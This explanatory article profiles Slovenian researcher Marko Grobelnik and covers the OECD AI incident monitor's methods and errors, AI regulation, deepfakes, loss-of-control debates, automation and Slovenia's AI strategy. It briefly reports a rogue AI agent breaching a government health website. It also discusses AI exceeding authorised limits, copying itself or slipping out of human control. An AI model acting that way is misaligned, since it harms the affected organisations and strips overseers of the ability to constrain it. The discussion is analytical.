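The same caution applies to the themes in the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026). The study sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share doesn't mean fewer incidents, because the total number of reports grew so much between 2022 and 2025 that a theme whose share halved would still have had about three-quarters more reports at the end.

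### How far to trust the entries

The monitor screens about 1,000 AI events a day and accepts a few dozen at most, so even a good classifier can add many wrong entries to the database. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the 1,000 are incidents or hazards. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest will produce 18 correct entries and about 10 wrong ones, so more than a third of the entries would be wrong. Checking each article separately should help, but the same models do the checking, so they may well repeat their mistakes. Neither the method note nor the Slovene paper gives an error rate.

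Of sixteen entries dated 9 and 10 November 2026, ten are incidents and six are hazards. The hazards are a German official's forecast of job losses, a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a bill, Norwegian limits on data centres, Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese components, Western worries about Chinese ports, and a police warning about cybercrime in Hyderabad. None is a near miss. They arguably fit "could plausibly lead to", but counting them measures how much people worry about AI as well as how often it nearly goes wrong. The Hyderabad entry also contradicts itself, because its summary describes "significant financial fraud" while the explanation for its label is that no harm had occurred yet.

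AIM's software also misclassifies some events as incidents. It counted 850 planned job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, on the grounds that they violated labour rights, but redundancies can be legal and these had not happened yet. The OECD does publish the software's reasoning next to each entry, so readers can spot such errors, and it states that it doesn't verify the news articles.

### What never reaches the news

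Grobelnik discussed several of AIM's limits on a panel with Tabassi and Sean McGregor, of the Digital Safety Research Institute, at an OECD conference on 12 December 2024. According to *Learning from AI incidents*, a post on the student blog The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy, he said that the media may miss smaller problems or ones that nobody reports in English, and that AIM needed to cover more languages. It may have done so since, as its November 2026 entries include local stories from Bulgaria, Serbia and Türkiye.

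He also said that the big increase came with ChatGPT and consisted mostly of "soft" incidents, in which nobody was physically hurt, because problematic content had become easy to make. Incidents with casualties had not increased, and he speculated that this was because people still gave AI little autonomy. AIM covers only civilian uses, so it excludes deaths in war. His explanation was reasonable at the time, but AI agents now do much more on their own, so it is worth tracking casualties separately from the total.

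An incident involving one of those agents shows how the dates in a news monitor can mislead. According to the OECD's entry, a rogue OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026. But the entry is dated 10 November, when the government's plan for an AI regulator was in the news, so a monthly chart based on that date would show the breach five months late.

A news monitor also can't record an incident until it becomes public, whereas a legal duty to report could alert the authorities sooner. The planned Australian regulator would require companies to report incidents quickly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, including its purpose and who must submit reports. The OECD's framework provides a reporting form but doesn't require anyone to fill it in.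 The OECD has long planned to let people submit incidents directly to AIM, but this is still under development, according to its method note.

### A database with human editors

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Its editors review each submission and decide what to include, which is much slower than AIM's process. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 new incidents between February and April 2026, or a little over one a day. But the editors can also add older incidents they missed, and Atherton had been searching the non-English press for these, while AIM looks mainly at the past four days.

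AIM is better for quickly noticing that a type of story is spreading, while the AI Incident Database is better for studying individual cases. They agree on the broad trend. In January 2026 TIME reported that malicious uses had grown most in the human-edited AI Incident Database, eightfold since 2022, and that deepfake videos now outnumbered incidents with self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. That matches what Grobelnik said about "soft" incidents. This only partly confirms his point, because both databases depend heavily on the press and would show the same rise if journalists had simply become more interested in deepfake stories.

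### Writing the definition and building the tool

Grobelnik co-chaired the group that defined AI incidents while his Laboratory helped build the system that counts them. The OECD intended the two jobs to go together and described AIM as a "reality check" on whether the definitions work in practice. Turning a definition into software soon shows where it is vague. Baude's lecture notes, for example, are a case that a committee might never think of.

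A group in this position could come to favour definitions that suit the data it already has. News articles contain plenty of warnings and forecasts, and under a broad definition of a hazard, all of them count. The Laboratory also has an interest in AIM's success, and the data come from Event Registry, the company that grew out of the Laboratory's research. There is no sign that any of this influenced the definitions. Grobelnik was one of four co-chairs, OECD staff did the drafting, national delegations reviewed the text, and the wording draws on the EU's AI Act. But the overlap is a good reason for people outside the project to check the results. They could take a few hundred AI events at random, including ones that AIM rejected, label them by hand without seeing AIM's labels, and publish how often the two sets of labels differ.

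## What does he say about AI's risks, future and regulation?

Grobelnik has sounded more worried about AI in recent years, though he still wants people to use it. In December 2020 he mainly wanted to demystify it. He called it "mainly a series of procedures" that anyone with high-school maths could master, according to the Slovenian Press Agency report *No need to fear robots or artificial intelligence*. By September 2026 he was warning that it was slipping out of human control. Some of his views are recorded in his own words in slides, interviews and press reports. For many others the source is a short English summary that the Laboratory posted on the Jožef Stefan Institute's site, which may simplify what he said.

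### Two lessons about regulation

In his Oslo slides of January 2025, Grobelnik lists two lessons from making AI policy at the OECD. One is that a "semantic gap" separates the legal and technical fields. Laws and treaties use abstract concepts, while engineers can only check what they can measure.

Non-discrimination, one of the values in the OECD principles, shows the problem. Suppose that a bank gets 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A 80 people would repay and in group B 50 would, and the bank's system predicts this perfectly. The bank could lend to everyone who would repay, or it could lend to 65 people in each group:

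| Measurement | Lend to all who would repay | Lend to 65 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who get a loan | A 80%, B 50% | A 65%, B 65% |
| Share of reliable applicants who get a loan | A 100%, B 100% | A 81%, B 100% |
| Share of loans that borrowers repay | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 77% |

Each row is a reasonable way to measure discrimination, but no sensible lending policy can make all three equal for both groups. The reason is that, in any group,

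share who get a loan × share of loans repaid = share who are reliable × share of reliable applicants who get a loan

Unless the bank turns away every reliable applicant, the three measurements can be the same for A and B only if both groups have the same share of reliable applicants. That share is 80% in A and 50% in B. An engineer can calculate every number in the table, but the word "non-discrimination" doesn't determine which row matters or whether group B's lower repayment rate is a result of past discrimination.

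Lawyers could reply that the vagueness is useful, because judges can apply a broad principle to cases that nobody foresaw, whereas companies can game a fixed number. Regulators can also choose a number when they want one. Since 1978, US agencies have generally treated a success rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination in hiring. The bank's first policy would fail that test, because 50 is 62.5% of 80. So the law can be made precise, but only if someone makes a political choice about which kind of fairness to prefer.

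Grobelnik says technology evolves faster than policymakers can regulate it. Around the end of 2025, he said AI was in a "wild west" phase for this reason, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's summary of an article.

The EU seems to have proved him right. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. But a major reason for the delay was that, after the law passed, standards bodies were still working on the technical standards that companies would use to show they complied. That fits the first lesson better than the second. Companies had also lobbied for lighter rules, so the delay was partly a choice.

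The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the amendment itself, so lawmakers can evidently act quickly when the harm is specific and easy to describe. Some laws don't need to change as the technology does. A ban on discrimination in lending, for instance, applies whether the bank uses a spreadsheet or a language model.

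### Six dangers to human rights

The slides also list "some of" the basic properties of AI systems that could endanger human rights. The bank examples in the last column are illustrations, not his:

| Property | Grobelnik's explanation | What could happen at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | AI can use data on the scale of everything people have put in digital form, and agents can call on other agents. People can't manage complexity beyond a certain point. | Several agents handle one application, and no employee can follow all the steps. |
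| Opacity | The models suit machines, not people, and don't explain themselves. | A rejected applicant can't find out why. |
| Speed | AI reacts faster than people can. | A faulty update rejects thousands of people before anyone notices. |
| Autonomous decisions | People are "out of the loop", and human and machine values may not match. | The system cuts losses by avoiding a whole neighbourhood. |
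| Unclear accountability | The chain of people and organisations involved is long. | The bank, the software company and the data supplier blame each other. |
| Weak robustness | AI is imperfect, and stable results are hard to guarantee. | A small change to the form reverses the decision. |

His explanation of autonomous decisions is a little odd, because he describes them on the slide as "due to" the mismatch in values. A bank usually automates decisions to save money, and the mismatch makes the automation dangerous.

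A more serious objection is that the six properties all describe the technology, while violations of rights often depend on how people use it. The wrong facial recognition match for the man from Atlanta was a failure of robustness, but he went to jail because police acted on it, so human involvement didn't protect him. A simple scoring sheet that any clerk can read may also discriminate. The six properties are therefore a poor test of whether a system violates rights. They are more useful for explaining why people may struggle to notice a violation, prove it and get it corrected.

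### Deepfakes and red lines

According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Strategic Access to AI* (2025), Grobelnik warned in a December 2025 interview with the Slovenian news site Siol that deepfakes and advanced information attacks pose unprecedented threats to democracy. AI has clearly made convincing fakes cheaper, but it is less clear that fakes are the main problem. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the second finding may no longer hold.

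Grobelnik made a similar point in a February 2021 interview with GOV.SI, where he said that the "infodemic" during the pandemic was not necessarily fake news, but news that was "only half true or misleading". People can write that kind of news without AI, and software that detects deepfakes won't catch it.

In February 2026 he took part in the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's summary, he spoke about monitoring AI in real time and the strategic risks of generative AI. The institute also mentions an urgent call for international "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do, but attributes it to the conference, not to him. The gap between legal and technical language would also be a problem for red lines. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission, for example,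 would need a test for what counts as a copy and someone with the access to run it.

### Is AI slipping out of control?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as models going so far beyond their authorised limits that "a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". Such warnings were in the news in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the fear that AI could escape human control. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, then wrote to governments and developers that the AI race was increasing existential risks, according to Mladina's *Tveganje brez primere* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher about to join OpenAI's board, went further, saying that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it and most could die, according to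 Siol's *Grozljiva napoved strokovnjaka za UI*.

The newspaper Delo asked Grobelnik and Ivan Bratko, another Slovenian AI researcher, how real this risk was. The Jožef Stefan Institute's notice of the article does not include their answers.

Grobelnik spoke about AI on 12 September at the Draga study days, a Slovene gathering near Trieste. Sternad (2026), in *Umetna inteligenca*, quotes him in Slovene as saying that people used to teach computers, but that computers now improve and learn by themselves. He added, "We are moving into a mechanism that is slipping out of human hands". The Laboratory's English summary of the event omits that last sentence.

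The remark is ambiguous. He connected it with systems that will do tasks independently, which is not yet a loss of control in the Institute for Security and Technology's sense. The danger begins when nobody can check a system's work or stop it. An accountant may work without supervision, but the employer can still check the books and fire them.

At the same event he compared AI to a magic wand that grants any number of wishes but has no ethics of its own, so it matters who uses it, for what and under which rules. The two images suggest different risks. The danger of a wand comes from its user, so rules for users can help. If the mechanism itself is slipping away, developers also need ways to limit and stop their systems.

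Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, a column in Fortune, asks whether it is time to stop discussing faulty AI models as if they were people. When a product fails, people normally ask what the manufacturer did wrong, and talk of a machine slipping away can distract from that. This is a fair objection when assigning blame, but it doesn't reduce the risk, since a system can be hard to stop whether or not it resembles a person.

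Bratko led the Jožef Stefan Institute's department for intelligent systems until 2002 and wrote a widely cited textbook on AI programming (Kapitanovič, 2023). At a round table at the Institute in October 2026, he argued that what matters for control is whether a system responds as one would expect from someone who understands the task, according to Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev Slovenije* (2026). He also wanted AI systems to justify their answers, so that people can judge the arguments as they would a human expert's.

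Another speaker, Marko Robnik Šikonja of the University of Ljubljana, said that approach was difficult because a system that does one task perfectly may not do as well at another. Good answers in a test therefore don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Justifications are also of limited use, because a language model can write a persuasive argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

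### How fast is AI moving?

At a business event in Ljubljana on 21 October 2026, Grobelnik said that AI was growing exponentially, that this "did not start yesterday" and that it would continue as long as at least some key parameters kept growing exponentially. This is the Jožef Stefan Institute's wording, which doesn't name the parameters. Without them, the forecast is nearly circular, because it predicts continued growth on the condition that growth continues.

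Grobelnik does name one parameter in his 2025 slides, "computers are ~4 times faster every year". Next to it he quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said that Moore's Law at its best would have made computing 100 times faster in a decade, but that Nvidia and others had made language models run a million times faster. The figure probably comes from this quotation, because a fourfold gain every year for ten years is about a millionfold. A hundredfold gain in a decade is only about 1.6 times a year. Grobelnik's claim about computers is too strong, because Huang's million also includes better algorithms and software, and Huang sells the chips.

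Faster computing also needn't make abilities grow exponentially. If every fourfold increase in computing adds five points to a test score, the score will go from 50 to 55 to 60 to 65 as computing goes from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64. This growth in the score is linear, though it can still be steep, and five points may matter a lot if they separate a system that needs help from one that doesn't.

The claim at Draga that computers now improve by themselves is easier to check. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to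 build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

Both can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to research while people still direct it. Little can be inferred about speed from the 88% figure alone, since directing one change may take a person a week and another a minute. Grobelnik was right if he meant that AI now does much of the work of improving AI, but wrong about at least this laboratory if he meant that it no longer needs people.

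In a talk in January 2025, Grobelnik predicted that the year's main topic would probably be "reasoning", meaning models that spend extra computing on a problem before they answer. The prediction came true. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 five days after the talk, and the other big developers soon had their own. It was a fairly safe prediction, since OpenAI had released its first such model the previous September. AI agents got nearly as much attention in 2025.

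The slides also include a longer-range prediction. A chart sorts AI by whether people can understand the model and whether they already know about what it studies. In the last box, for AI "to come", models that nobody can interpret discover things that nobody knows. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, including many that no one had worked out before, arguably belonged there already. People can't easily interpret the model, but they can check its predictions in the laboratory, so opaque AI can be useful to science if its results can be tested.

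In *Krasni novi um*, a television series that began in September 2026, Grobelnik predicts that humanoid robots will be an ordinary sight in the streets by about 2031, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute. Some Slovenian companies are already getting such robots. Operating in a street is much harder than in a factory, however, because a robot there has to cope with children, dogs, ice and traffic. Some street jobs, such as delivering parcels on a flat pavement, also don't require legs. Orest Jarh of the Technical Museum of Slovenia made a similar point about factories in the 2020 debate that STA reported, saying, "A factory robot does not need two legs." The forecast would be easier to judge if it named a place, since robots could be common in Shenzhen long before they are in Ljubljana.

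### Work and income

Grobelnik has worried about jobs for years. In 2021 he told GOV.SI about a lecture he had given to farmers on fruit-picking robots, which would cut the farmers' costs but leave several people without an income. He said some jobs would "definitely become redundant" and "sooner or later a new social contract will be needed" because of how wealth would otherwise be distributed. In 2026, when a group of experts described Slovenia in 2061, he warned, in the Jožef Stefan Institute's English version, that "work is decoupling from earnings".

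Suppose a farm pays ten pickers €20,000 a year each and replaces them with robots that cost €80,000 a year. The farm produces as much fruit as before, but the pickers lose €200,000. The robot company gets €80,000 of that, and the farmer keeps the other €120,000 unless competition forces him to pass some of it to shoppers through lower prices. The country is no poorer, but income has moved from workers to owners. A new social contract would have to move some of it back, through taxes and benefits or by giving more people a share in the machines. Grobelnik didn't tell GOV.SI which he would prefer.

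Economists would object that machines have replaced jobs for two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment, because people moved into new kinds of work. The debate at Draga left out this objection. The moderator, Breda Susič, said that about 92 million jobs could disappear by 2040. The number seems to come from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which gives it for 2030 and also projects 170 million new jobs. Grobelnik's argument depends on the idea that AI, unlike earlier machines, could learn the new jobs too. That is possible, but evidence from past automation can't settle it. Sternad also quotes a prediction that programming will soon disappear as a profession, but doesn't make clear who made it.

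### Slovenia between the US and China

Grobelnik sees access to the best AI as a strategic question for a small country. In the Siol interview he supported the Slovenian government's plan for a national platform that would give citizens and businesses premium models in place of free, less reliable ones. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute, he thought the platform would make it easier for start-ups and researchers to begin. In early 2026 he also spoke of a growing gap between those with powerful computing and those without it.

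But Slovenia may have bigger gaps than access. About 62% of its people used generative AI in early 2026, up 24 percentage points in a year, and 38% of companies used AI, as Primorske novice reports from official statistics. Only 9% of companies had written guidelines for it. In the conclusions of a forum on AI, the Office of the President of Slovenia says the country is one of the few in Europe without systematic computer science teaching, and that it needs stable investment and has to keep its best people. Subscriptions to better models wouldn't solve these problems. The statistics don't separate free tools from paid ones, though, so many people may still be stuck with weak models. The government plans a competence centre to bring AI expertise into companies, according to a speech on GOV.SI.

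A platform built on foreign models would also make Slovenia more dependent on the companies that own them. The economist Sašo Polanec, another of the experts who described Slovenia in 2061, thought the main challenge would be to use AI without depending entirely on global technology giants. China has the same problem of dependence on a much larger scale. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute, Grobelnik told Bloomberg Adria in 2026 that China's chip industry still lacks many of the components and tools it needs to compete with the United States on equal terms.

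At the October event in Ljubljana he divided the AI industry into eleven layers: rare earths, energy, graphics chips, data centres, data, algorithms, models, the environment in which models run, agents, applications and physical AI, such as robots. He said applications are where companies add value and make money. This is doubtful so far for the industry as a whole, because the chipmaker Nvidia has made far larger profits than almost anyone who sells AI applications. The claim makes more sense as advice to Slovenia, since a country of two million people can't realistically build its own chip industry, but a small team can build a useful application.

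His colleague Blaž Kažič presented one at the same event. The Institute had built a system for Slovenian Sovereign Holding, which manages the state's shares in companies. The system cut the time to prepare a report from a day to a few hours or even minutes. Every figure in a report has to come with a source. Kažič noted that text is easy to generate but harder to verify, so the people who check the reports may end up with most of the remaining work.
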